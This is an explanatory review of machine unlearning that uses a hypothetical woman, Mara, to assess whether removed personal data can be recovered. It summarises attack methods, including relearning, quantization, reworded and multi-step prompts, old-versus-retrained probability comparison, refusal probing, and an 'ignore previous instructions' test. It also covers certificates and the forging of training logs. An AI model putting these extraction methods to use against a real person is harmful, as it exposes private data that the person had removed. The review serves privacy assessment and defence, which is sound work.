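Hardly any of these tests involve someone like Mara. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) comes closer than most. Its experiment took a model that could draw two particular people, removed one and then tried to recover that person. The paper's own removal method resisted the attack almost as well as retrained models did, and better than an existing method designed to stop removed concepts from returning. This is encouraging, but a model that draws two clearly distinct people is a much easier case than one trained on billions of pictures.

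### Which tests count as reasonable means

The legal standard covers means reasonably likely to be used, so the relevant tests depend on what the developer releases. For a website, they include ordinary prompts, and uploaded pictures if the service accepts them. They should not include calculated starting noise if customers have no way to supply it, although the developer's own engineers still could.

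Optimised prompts should count too, because the search for them took between 7 and 15 minutes on average in the tests by Chatthee and colleagues, and researchers have published programs that do it. If the original weights are public, Mara's former partner could use them to prepare prompts and then try those prompts on the website, much as Weng and colleagues did with embeddings.

They say access to a cleaned model's weights is rarely realistic. This may be true of a model that stays on a company's servers, but anyone can download Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the version of Flux that Jiang and colleagues attacked. For open weights, every level of access is reasonably likely, including further training. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, regulators should consider direct access to closed models too.

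If the developer has already published the original weights, Mara's former partner can use those instead of attacking the cleaned version. Removal then helps only against people who use the cleaned version, and even a perfect test result for that version would not make her safe.

When a test starts from Mara's photographs, the assessor also needs to run it on volunteers who were never in the training data. Suppose the model draws 90% of the volunteers recognisably, using embeddings learned from their photographs. A recognisable image of Mara made the same way then shows what the technique can add to a model, and is little evidence of what the model had kept. If the technique works for Mara but fails for nearly all the volunteers, the model probably kept some information about her. Testing volunteers costs much less than retraining a reference model, but the comparison is rougher because some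 faces are easier to draw than others.

The assessor must also be able to recognise Mara in the results. Researchers can use existing detectors to recognise celebrities' faces, but no such detector recognises hers, so someone must keep photographs of her for the test, as they would for an output filter.

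## Extraction tests on language models after unlearning

An answer about Mara is easier to judge than a picture of her, because a tester can compare the answer with the staff list or the race results. Researchers have mostly tested approximate unlearning methods, such as gradient ascent and NPO, which adjust the weights of an existing model. These methods usually stop a model from answering questions about the removed information, but the knowledge often returns after a little further training, after someone compresses the model, or when a tester rewords the question. Full retraining largely avoids these problems, but it has its own weakness if somebody still has the old model.

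### Further training

In early tests, researchers retrained the unlearned model on the text it was meant to forget, and the knowledge came back quickly. This is weak evidence that the model had kept anything, because the training supplied the answers. Later tests used text that did not contain the answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers used unlearning to remove a passage of a Harry Potter novel from a model. The model reproduced the passage after they trained it on general descriptions of the characters.

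Yoon and colleagues tested unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors. They removed ten authors and then briefly trained the model on one of two sets of questions. The first set covered other facts about the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces. The second covered the full names of different authors, in much the same wording as the removed questions. The second set brought back more of the missing names with all three unlearning methods, even though questions in the first set could contain those names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the second set restored names within a few updates, while the first restored none. The method that suppressed the names fastest was also especially easy to reverse.

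Mara's entry could return this way by accident if a company trains the cleaned language model on its clients' staff lists, which have the same layout as her old employer's. As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues propose rewriting the material to be forgotten in many different sentence forms before unlearning. This made relearning much less effective and did less damage to the model.

It is less clear whether completely unrelated text can restore knowledge. In one of the benchmarks that Yoon and colleagues re-examined, meaningless filler text restored knowledge about as well as text about Harry Potter. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested different unlearning methods on hazardous biology and computer security. A few related examples fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated examples did not.

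Newer unlearning methods have not stopped models from relearning removed data. In one TOFU test, the method in *BLADE* (2026) had a leakage score of 0.01, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for seven other methods, but its unlearning weakened after a single pass of training on the removed data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models relearn rapidly after gradient ascent, NPO or training to answer "I don't know". Its own method resists relearning better, but not as well as retraining. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, cite a finding that even one step of further training can be enough for a model to relearn.

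*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why further training can restore unlearned knowledge. Most unlearning methods change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes to the weaker patterns last longer, so the paper's method concentrates on them, and it substantially reduced the recovery of knowledge.

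### Rounding the weights

Developers and users often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to save memory. In a common 4-bit format, each weight can take only 16 values, multiplied by a scale shared with other weights. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes quantization as the standard final step before release. Quantization can therefore restore removed knowledge without anyone attacking the model.

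*QUAIL* (2026) explains how rounding can undo unlearning. Suppose the nearest permitted values are 0.312 and 0.313. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.3122 to 0.3123, the computer stores both as 0.312 and the change is lost. Sadhu and colleagues found that the typical change to a weight was between 47 and 828 times smaller than the gap between permitted values.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, measured the effect of 4-bit rounding using MUSE, a benchmark that includes BBC news articles. On average, the cleaned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the removed articles at full precision, and about 54% after rounding. With one version of NPO, rounding raised the score for removed knowledge from 36.6 to 53.7, and the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep from 33.3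 to 48.8. Rounding therefore seems to have reversed much of the edit, including its damage to the knowledge meant to be kept.

Sadhu and colleagues found a much smaller effect on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where rounding restored at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Some methods appeared to survive rounding only because they had hardly changed the model.

This weakness looks easier to fix than relearning. Sadhu and colleagues make the changes to selected weights large enough to survive rounding, and *KUDA* (2026) reports a method whose forgetting mostly survived both 4-bit and 8-bit rounding. In the NPO example, Wang and colleagues' method reduced the score for removed knowledge from 53.7 to 29.3, but the score for knowledge meant to be kept also fell, from 48.8 to 31.6. Whichever method they use, developers can repeat their removal tests on every compressed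 version they publish.

### Asking in another way

Further training requires access to the weights or a service that trains models for customers, but anyone with an account can reword a question. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that unlearning works by shifting a model's focus away from key words. Prompts that emphasised those words recovered about twice as much removed knowledge as random sampling of the model's answers did.

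Questions that require several steps of reasoning can also expose a removed fact. The cleaned model might refuse to name Mara's old employer but correctly say which town that employer is in. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models and found that multi-step questions could recover removed knowledge, sometimes more easily than direct ones.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found that the models' internal activity still carried the removed knowledge, although the final stage no longer turned it into words. This would explain why a different question can bring it out. A tester who only repeats the developer's questions about Mara will miss such leaks.

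### Comparing the old model with the retrained one

*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that an attacker who has both the old model and the fully retrained one can extract more of the removed data than from either model alone. Researchers widely regard full retraining as the safest form of unlearning.

Their attacker knows the beginning of a removed passage and wants the rest. At each point, both models give a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The attack scores each candidate as follows:

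score = log(new probability) + w × [log(old probability) − log(new probability)]

The setting w controls the weight given to the difference between the models. With w = 2, the score is log((old probability)² / new probability).

Suppose the text so far is "Mara works for the". The old model gives "council" a probability of 40% and "harbour" 30%, so on its own it would choose the wrong word. The retrained model gives "council" 45% and "harbour" 6%. The attack scores each word by squaring the old model's probability and dividing by the retrained model's. "Council" scores about 0.36 (0.40² / 0.45) and "harbour" scores 1.5 (0.30² / 0.06), so the attack correctly chooses "harbour". It also ignores any word to which the old model gives an extremely low probability, because a word with a tiny probability in both models could otherwise get a misleadingly high score.

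Wu and colleagues tested the attack on two small models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B. The table shows how often each approach exactly reproduced the rest of a removed passage.

| Removed data and model | Retrained model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE news, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU authors, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
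| TOFU authors, Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

They also created 1,000 artificial medical records and removed 100 of them. The attacker started with details such as the patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. The retrained model alone completed none of the removed records exactly, the old model alone completed 14%, and the two models together completed 21%.

Under the anonymity test, the old model counts as additional information. Someone who has only the retrained model can extract almost nothing about these patients, but someone who also kept the old one can extract a good deal. Most of the leak comes from the old model, which the attacker already had. The retrained model adds to the leak because the two models differ mainly in whether they were trained on the removed records, so differences between their outputs help the attacker decide which of the old model's partly memorised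 details to trust.

An assessor could easily miss this leak. If the developer has deleted everything about Mara, the retrained model passes the EDPB's comparison with a model trained without her data, because it is such a model. The assessor can find the leak only by also considering the earlier version, just as the two Australian health datasets revealed more together than separately.

The attacker may not need the old weights if someone saved the probabilities that a service returned with its text during an earlier attempt to extract data. An attacker who saved only ordinary text could not run this version of the attack. The experiments are also narrower in scope than the term "exact retraining" suggests. Wu and colleagues started both models from the same publicly available weights and repeated only the later training on the benchmark data, rather than retraining a large commercial model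 from the beginning.

Handling many removal requests at once may not hide Mara either, since the amount of removed data made relatively little difference to the attack. Adding unrelated new data during retraining reduced the attack's success only slightly, even with ten times as much new data as removed data. Adding random noise during training worked better, but with enough noise to largely cancel the attack's advantage, the model lost most of what it had learned from the data it was meant to keep.

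The attack was less successful against approximate unlearning. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, its combined success rate was between 7.3% and 9.0%, compared with 12.0% after exact retraining. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the damage approximate methods do to the model, which makes comparing the models before and after unlearning less informative. The lower rate is a weak reason to prefer approximate methods, because further training can reverse them.

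### Refusals that identify a person

Even if nobody can recover the removed answer, a model's behaviour may reveal whom the developer removed. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, tested an attacker who has no old model, sees only ordinary text answers and doesn't know who is missing. The attacker does have examples of questions that the model should still answer. The attack has four stages:

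1. A program collects names from those questions and turns the questions into templates, such as "Where was [name] born?"
2. It tries a wide range of names and templates and scores how much each answer resembles a refusal.
3. It spends most of its remaining questions on the names and templates that look most promising, then asks about the leading candidates again to confirm the result.
4. It puts the identified name into all the templates and keeps the questions that the model refuses.

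The tests covered three models, three unlearning methods and three datasets. When a model had unlearned a single person or other named item, the attack identified that item every time. It also reconstructed 86% of the unlearned questions on one dataset, 87% on TOFU and 95% on the third. On TOFU, it used 5,000 questions out of roughly 800,000 possible combinations, and a version that stopped early needed about half as many.

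The reconstructed questions can themselves be sensitive. Au and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant from which a developer has removed the connection between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant answers other questions about the patient but refuses that one, the refusal suggests the connection the developer wanted to hide. Similarly, if the language model refused only questions about Mara and the planning dispute, that would suggest both that she had asked for removal and what she wanted removed.

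On one dataset, NPO suppressed the forgotten answers so completely that the models' replies shared no words with them, but the attack still reconstructed 96% of the questions. Ordinary tests would have missed this because they check only whether the model still gives the answer.

The 100% figure comes from an easier search than a real attacker would face. The tests used between 24 and 223 candidate names, whereas a commercial model's training data contains millions. When two people were removed at once, the attack still ranked both above everyone else, but it sometimes gave the wrong number of removed people. On average, between a third and two fifths of the reconstructed questions were wrong. The attack needs the forgotten name to appear in the remaining data, so it might miss Mara if the developer had deleted every mention of her. But her former partner already knows her name, so he can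 skip the search and compare the model's answers about her with its answers about other private people.

### Leaving the data out from the start

One response to the failures of approximate unlearning is to filter the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about potentially dangerous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to teach the models this material with up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, and the filtering did not noticeably harm other abilities.

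This is the strongest evidence here for a model that *no longer holds* something, or in this case never did. It applies only partly to Mara, because learning a field of biology takes a great deal of text, while anyone can teach a model her employer's name with a few sentences. The result with unrelated text is more relevant to her, because it suggests that a properly filtered model contains nothing about her that could resurface when a company trains it for another purpose.

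Filtering for a person is also harder than filtering for a subject. O'Brien and colleagues could discard more than they needed to, and their stricter filter removed more than 8% of all documents. A developer can't delete every page about harbour towns to be sure of removing every mention of Mara.

The filtered models could still answer dangerous biology questions when the prompt contained the necessary passage, so filtering would not stop a chatbot from repeating a staff list it found through a web search. If the developer had already released a model that included her, an attacker could also compare it with the filtered one in the way Wu and colleagues describe.

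### Copying the cleaned model into a fresh one

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to test whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something still has that knowledge.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one relearned the language much faster than the other learned it. They also trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the same English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. An experiment with arithmetic showed the same pattern. Matching the outputs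 of a model retrained without the data is therefore not enough to show that the weights have lost the knowledge.

A fresh student distilled from an ordinary unlearned model was also much harder to retrain than its teacher, and sometimes nearly as hard as a model trained on filtered data. Many developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, so they could run an unlearning method first. For those who don't, Lee and colleagues offer a compromise that partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then repairs them by distillation. At its strongest, this method matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

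The evidence comes mostly from models with 100 million weights and from broad abilities such as Korean and multiplication, rather than facts about one person. In a more realistic test on a model with two billion weights, the compromise method lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about 5% on average. Lee and colleagues think this happened because they used too little data for the repair.

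Distillation copies whatever the teacher still reveals. If the cleaned model still gives Mara's real employer a probability of 40%, a student trained to match its probabilities will probably learn to do the same. Distillation can also copy refusals. *DUET* (2026) trains a student to imitate a teacher instructed not to discuss a topic. When testers told the models to ignore previous instructions, the teacher's score for forgotten Harry Potter answers rose from 4.5 to 37.6, but the student's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. The student therefore leaks less, but an attacker could still look for the topics it refuses to discuss.

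### Withdrawing old versions

The comparison attack depends on the old model, so the developer can try to make that model unavailable. If the developer has always kept the model on its own servers, it can switch off the old version and delete the weights. New attackers then have only the retrained model, which revealed almost nothing by itself in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The developer can also stop its service from returning probabilities, although this doesn't affect any that people have already saved.

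Withdrawing a model is much less effective when its weights are open. The developer can remove the download link, but O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can withdraw all existing copies. Users also often keep earlier versions for ordinary reasons, such as further training. An assessor should therefore assume that a determined person can get the old model, and that retraining, like removal from a published image model, protects Mara only from people who don't use an old copy.

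### Imitating ignorance

The attack on refusals suggests making the model behave instead as though it had never heard of Mara. Au and colleagues call this goal behavioural indistinguishability, meaning that nobody should be able to tell from the model's answers whether a question concerns something it has forgotten. They propose it as a research direction and have not tested a method that achieves it.

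LUNAR, one of the unlearning methods attacked, steers the model's internal activity towards the state in which it would normally say that it doesn't know something. The attack reconstructed 78% of the forgotten questions after LUNAR, compared with 94% after NPO and 97% after a related method, but it still identified the missing person every time. Varying the wording of refusals probably wouldn't help much, because the attack detects refusals by their meaning and combines evidence from many questions. Refusing more questions about more people makes the model less useful and may still leave a detectable boundary.

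A better imitation would have to guess about Mara the way it guesses about comparable people. The developer can't know what those guesses should be without a retrained reference model or a good estimate of its answers.

Lee and colleagues found that a model can answer exactly like one that never learned something and still relearn it unusually fast. This might not harm Mara if customers can only question the model through a website. But if the developer publishes the weights, a company that trains the model on other people's staff lists could bring her entry back.

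## What a removal certificate can prove

Suppose an assessor sends 10,000 random prompts to the cleaned image model and never gets Mara's face. A useful certificate must also cover prompts that nobody has tried. How much it can certify about them depends largely on whether future users' prompts resemble the assessor's.

### From clean queries to an upper limit

Let p be the share of prompts that produce her face. If the assessor draws n prompts at random, the probability that none of them produces it is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

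(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 10,000 clean prompts, the limit is about 0.03%. If customers later send 100 million similar prompts, this result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 pictures of Mara. To lower the limit to one expected picture, the assessor would need 300 million clean prompts.

The calculation assumes that the assessor recognises her every time. If the face detector misses half of the pictures that show her, the limit doubles. At 95% confidence, the method may also set the limit too low up to one time in 20. A developer that certifies the removal of 1,000 people this way could have too low a limit for about 50 of them.

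### When the attacker searches

A test on randomly sampled prompts estimates the risk only from customers who write prompts like the assessor's, and Mara's former partner isn't one of them. Suppose one prompt in a million would produce her face, and all of those prompts mention a red jacket and a harbour race. An assessor who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing them all, but her former partner knows about the jacket and the race, so he could find one on his first attempt. A program that optimises prompts can find one without being given those details, because it uses each failure to choose a better wording.

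To measure how much searching for prompts matters, Mansi and colleagues removed sexual content from SD-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, using ESD, UCE and TraSCE (which needs no training). They then attacked the three resulting models with automated prompt searches, repeating each attack from five random starting points.

| Removal method | Average success with 100 queries | Average success with 10,000 queries | Highest run with 10,000 queries |
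|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | 80% |

A developer who stopped at 100 queries would have reported a perfect score for all three methods. The success rates were still rising at 10,000 queries, so these results don't show where they would level off.

An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of queries used. The anonymity test gives some guidance on how many to run, because it covers the means that people are reasonably likely to use. An attacker can run ten thousand automated queries for little money, so an assessor could hardly justify stopping at 100.

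### A certificate for leakage

Mansi and colleagues propose a certificate that should not depend on how long an attacker has searched. For each removed concept, their procedure is:

1. Software converts a prompt about the concept into an embedding. It then shifts the embedding by a random distance along a direction that separates prompts about the concept from other prompts.
2. A text detector checks whether the shifted embedding still expresses the concept. If not, the procedure cautiously counts the attempt as a possible leak.
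3. If the embedding does express the concept, the cleaned model generates a picture from it, using fresh random noise.
4. A picture detector checks whether the result shows the concept.

The procedure adds the share of failed shifts, the share of pictures that show the concept, the error rates of both detectors, and a margin for sampling error in each of the four figures. With 99% confidence, the total is an upper limit on how often the model would produce the concept under this kind of testing.

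The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent trials, the probability that the true rate exceeds the observed one by ε or more is at most e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ gives the number of trials:

N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is a margin and δ is a risk of error, and both are unrelated to the ε and δ in (ε,δ)-unlearning. For the text measurements, Mansi and colleagues chose ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.001, which requires 138,156 trials. For images, which take longer to generate, they accepted ε = 0.015 and δ = 0.004, which requires 12,270. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials.

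The first test applied the procedure to an unedited model, SDXL-Turbo, with violence as the concept. The limit was 73.7%. Pictures in which the detector found violence contributed 15.8 percentage points, less than a quarter of the total. The rest came from failed shifts (26.8 points), the two detectors' errors (27.1 points) and sampling (4 points).

### What the celebrity results show

The gap between the certificate's limit and the success rate of ordinary attacks was largest for celebrities. The researchers removed ten of them, including Bill Clinton and Shirley Temple, using six methods. SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most to the removed concept, had an average limit of 65.2% on SD-Turbo, while the three attacks succeeded 7.4% to 13.3% of the time. For ESD on SDXL-Turbo, the limit was 54.2% and the best attack reached 10.8%. The two figures were much closer for UCE on SD-Turbo,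 with a limit of 5.3% and a best attack of 3.4%.

An upper limit alone doesn't show that the attacks missed leakage, though Mansi and colleagues see the large gaps as evidence that they did. SSD may leak far more than the attacks found, or the limit may be high because it includes a large allowance for failed shifts and detector errors, as it did for the unedited model. A high limit is a good reason to withhold a certificate, even though it doesn't prove that the celebrity is still in the model.

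Some of the low limits are also puzzling. On SD-Turbo, the text detector was right 94.2% of the time on average and the picture detector 93.1%. Their errors and the sampling margins would add up to almost 17%, more than three times the whole limit for UCE on celebrities. That limit is consistent with the average accuracies only if the detectors were much more accurate on celebrities than on other concepts.

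The sampling margins also keep the limit from falling below 4%, or four million pictures in 100 million attempts, even if the cleaned model never drew the person and both detectors were perfect. Hoeffding's inequality gives a needlessly loose limit for such rare events. If all 12,270 pictures were clean, the calculation behind the 3/n rule would give a limit of about 0.045% at the same confidence, instead of 1.5%. A better formula could make the certificate much more useful when a person has been removed well.

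The large number of trials is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers produced them from only 600 prompts per concept, applying about 230 random shifts to each. Hoeffding's inequality still applies because the shifts are random and independent, but the result covers only the area around those 600 prompts. A prompt that leads to Mara through her jacket and the harbour may fall outside that area.

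In 4 of the 36 combinations of model, method and type of concept, an ordinary attack recovered the removed concept more often than the certified limit allowed. On SD-Turbo, for example, one attack succeeded 50.2% of the time in recovering art styles that a method called MACE had removed, although the limit was 42.7%. This can happen because the certificate limits an *average* over random shifts in one direction, while an attacker looks for the worst case in any direction. Mansi and colleagues point out that the successful prompts were mostly gibberish and call them unrealistic. That is a weak defence, since published programs produce such prompts automatically and Mara's former partner wouldn't care whether they made sense.

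The procedure takes about 25 minutes per concept on one processor, less time than two of the three attacks take. It would still be difficult to apply to Mara, because the picture detector learns from generated pictures of the person, and the developer may have none if the original model couldn't draw her from her name.

### Why no fixed set of tests can prove absence

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of tests, no number of them can settle whether a skill has been removed from a model. The tester can send inputs to the edited model and see the outputs but can't look inside. The model has the skill wherever a certain output is above zero, so the skill counts as removed only if that output is zero or less for *every* input in a chosen range.

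The proof hides a narrow peak between the tests. Suppose the tester tries the inputs 0.500 and 0.502 and nothing in between. Three extra neurons can produce

peak(x) = 1,000 × [r(x − 0.5004) − 2r(x − 0.5010) + r(x − 0.5016)]

where r(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Below 0.5004 all three terms are zero, and above 0.5016 they cancel out. In between, the result rises to 0.6 at x = 0.501 and falls back to zero. If the rest of the model contributes −0.3, the output is −0.3 at both test points but reaches +0.3 at 0.501. The tester reports that the skill has gone, yet it survives between 0.5007 and 0.5013.

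More tests don't help, because any finite number of them leaves gaps, and the peak can be narrow enough to fit in one. Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help either. Suppose such a procedure follows fixed rules and approves a model that has lost the skill. Someone can note which inputs it tried and add a peak that avoids them all. The procedure would then try the same inputs, get the same answers and approve the altered model too.

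Uddin and colleagues built an edited model that passed a grid of 40,401 tests and 300 random ones. A solver, a program that reasons about the weights directly, then found an input where the model still had the skill. They also looked for peaks that nobody had planted. They found none among 160 ordinarily trained models with two or three inputs, but three among 160 with four or five inputs. Each of the three had passed a full grid and 1,000 random tests.

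The researchers then tried two million random inputs, and none hit these pockets of surviving skill. By the 3/n rule, the pockets cover at most 0.00015% of the inputs. That limit is correct, but it would still be false to claim that the skill is gone.

### What the impossibility proof leaves open

The main proof doesn't cover random tests, because nobody can place a peak to avoid inputs that the tester hasn't yet chosen. If the skill survives on a fraction s of inputs, m random tests all miss it with probability (1 − s)^m. Random tests can therefore support a claim, at a stated confidence, that the skill is rare, but not that it is absent.

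The proof also assumes that inputs can vary by any amount, however small. This assumption fits the case where someone feeds numerical embeddings into a downloaded model. A text box with a length limit accepts only a finite number of prompts, so a tester could in principle try them all, although in practice there are far too many.

Inspecting the weights is the most promising approach. A solver can prove that an edited model lacks a skill for every input in a range, and Uddin and colleagues did this for several small networks. Their exact method went no further than a language-model-like network with an internal width of eight. A less exact method worked on a network with two layers and a width of 64, which is still tiny compared with a commercial model. That proof covered only very small changes to the embeddings, and replacing a single word moved them about 324 times as far as the proof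 allowed.

These proofs also need a precise rule for when the skill is present. Uddin and colleagues used rules such as whether one symbol occurs more often than another. No formula defines a recognisable picture of Mara, so a solver has no exact statement to prove. A rule for her employer's name is easier to write, although a model could also reveal the employer by describing the building.

### A certificate that the retrained model failed

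A test can also be too strict. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) checked whether a model that had never seen the removed facts would pass their own certificate. They taught invented facts to nine small language models, each in five random versions. For each of the 45 versions, they also made a retrained reference, which learned the facts to be kept but not those to be removed.

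Their original certificate had three conditions:

- The model must show no sign of the removed facts when testers phrase them in new ways.
- Its error on the facts to be kept must be at most 0.5, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 61%.
- After someone teaches it the removed facts again, its behaviour on other material must differ from the original model's by at most 0.5.

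The retrained reference met the condition on removed facts in 43 of the 45 cases, the condition on kept facts in 11, and the condition on relearning in 7. It met all three conditions in one case.

The limits on kept facts and relearning were unrealistic. The original model, which had learned the facts to be kept, met the limit for them in only 4 cases. Its typical error was 1.20, equivalent to a probability of about 30%. The relearning limit was unrealistic because extra training changes any model somewhat. When Yang and Yeung retaught the original model facts it already knew, its behaviour drifted beyond the limit in 31 cases, and longer training generally caused more drift. A cleaned model that failed this certificate might therefore have been no worse than the ideal.

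Comparing a cleaned model with the retrained one, the common alternative, was too lenient a test when it used only familiar wordings. When the removed facts were reworded, models that had looked adequate on this test still gave them roughly 17 times the probability expected for facts they had never learned.

The condition on removed facts was much more reliable. In a final test with wordings that the researchers had kept sealed, the original model failed the condition in all 45 cases and the retrained one met it in 44. But a model can meet this condition and still hold the facts. Yang and Yeung added a fixed penalty to the original model's scores for the forbidden answers, which left its knowledge intact. The altered model met the condition in 28 cases. In 12 it also passed a fuller set of tests that compared its answers with the retrained model's and checked what it had kept.

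Yang and Yeung then rebuilt the certificate around the performance of the retrained reference. Because training involves chance, they retrained several references more than once and used the differences between runs as the tolerance. The new version passed 38 of 820 cleaned models, in 15 of the 45 cases, and returned "uncertified" in the other 30. This third result is valuable because an assessor without enough evidence shouldn't have to choose between pass and fail.

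However, 29 of the 38 approvals came from the model family whose retrained versions differed most from one another. When the researchers applied the smallest tolerance to every family, only four approvals remained. So a developer whose training runs vary more would find it easier to get a certificate.

Removal is also harder to certify when the removed facts can be guessed. On TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, every cleaned model failed the condition on removed facts, because even the retrained reference could partly guess the authors' details from the style of the remaining biographies. A test that allowed no correct answers would likewise fail a retrained model that correctly guesses Mara's employer.

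### Testing a claimed ε

The guarantees of (ε,δ)-unlearning avoid some of these problems, because they limit how far cleaned models can differ in any respect from retrained ones. An assessor still has to know whether a developer's claimed ε is true. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests this by running the entire procedure many times. Each run trains a model on a random half of a pool of examples and then removes that half from the model. A program guesses from the cleaned model which examples had been in the training data. If it guesses right too often, ε must be at least a certain size.

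Such an audit can show that a claim is false, but finding no violation doesn't confirm the claim. One of the audited methods adds noise to the weights and has a proof that holds for neural networks. The audit found a minimum ε of about zero for this method, even when the researchers set it to guarantee only ε = 100,000, which is no protection. The audit can't show whether the method removes data far better than its proof guarantees or the guessing program is too weak.

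The test was much more informative about methods without a valid proof. On a set of small photographs, gradient ascent followed by ordinary training had an ε of at least 79.5. The same approach scored only 0.17 on a text model trained on Shakespeare, so a good result on one model doesn't predict the result on another. The worst score on the photographs, 142.5, came from a method with a proven guarantee, but the proof assumes that the error surface is shaped like a single bowl, which isn't true of the neural network in the test. A certificate issued on the basis of the proof, without checking this assumption, would have been badly wrong.

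For these methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 50 training-and-removal runs to prepare the guesses and 10 more to test them. That many runs is practical for a small classifier but hardly for a commercial generator. The result also describes how the procedure behaves over many runs, not the particular model Mara's former partner will use.

A particular model can also keep traces that an (ε,δ) guarantee doesn't rule out. When Hsu and colleagues slightly altered the pictures removed from the CIFAR-10 photograph set, the cleaned classifier was better than the retrained one at recognising more than 7% of them. They call this residual knowledge, and they reduced it by penalising a model during removal for recognising altered copies.

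They also proved that some disagreement between the two models is unavoidable, but only by assuming that the models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs, which is odd for models that are supposed to be alike. The proof also guarantees only a tiny probability of disagreement when δ is small, no more than about 0.003% with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The experiments are better evidence, though they concern classifiers, and only one of the eight existing methods tested on CIFAR-10 came with a formal guarantee.

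### Why the weights cannot show how they were made

The claim that data was *never used* is about a model's history. An assessor might try to verify it by comparing the cleaned weights with retrained ones, or by asking for the training records. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that neither would be enough, because different data can produce the same weights.

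Training usually adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples, using the average of the examples' slopes. Suppose a batch contains Mara's photograph and a picture of a bridge, with slopes of 4 and 2 for some weight, which average 3. Two other pictures with slopes of 5 and 1 have the same average, so they would change that weight by the same amount. A real model has a vast number of weights, but someone with plenty of pictures can look for a substitute batch whose average slopes closely match the original batch's for all the weights.

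A dishonest developer could exploit this without changing the model. It would replace every batch in the original training log that included Mara with a similar batch that didn't. An inspector who repeated each step would get almost the same weights as recorded and conclude that the developer had trained without her. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on individual training steps of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With large batches, the forged steps missed the recorded weights by only about 0.000001.

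*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes a simple attack that replaces each removed example with the most similar remaining one of the same kind. The attack might replace a photograph of Mara with one of another woman at the same race.

Later work suggests that forging is harder than these experiments imply. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of possible examples could replace a given one. Under certain assumptions, this share shrinks in proportion to t^((d−r)/2), where t is the inspector's tolerance, d is the number of values in an example and r depends on the model. If the exponent is 10, a tolerance 100 times stricter divides the share by 10^20. A forger would therefore need unusual examples, which an inspector might detect with statistical tests. Dixit and colleagues also cite experiments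 in which forged batches caused larger errors than the ordinary noise of training.

That weakens the practical threat, but the burden of proof stays where Thudi and colleagues put it. The calculation covers examples drawn at random, but a forger would search for suitable ones. An inspector would also need the full log and the training data to detect a forgery, not just the finished weights.

### Proving the process

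Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can demonstrate unlearning only by showing that it carried out a suitable procedure, in a way that outsiders can audit. For Mara, the evidence would have to cover the retraining run. An inspector could watch the run, or the developer could use cryptography to prove what its computers did.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the private data in it. This would suit a developer that wants to keep its weights secret and can't publish other people's photographs. The framework also aims to resist forging. Proving that each step was calculated correctly would not be enough, because a forged step is also calculated correctly, but on a substituted batch. Forgers need to choose their batches freely, so one possible safeguard is to make the developer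 fix the order of the data in advance with a public random number.

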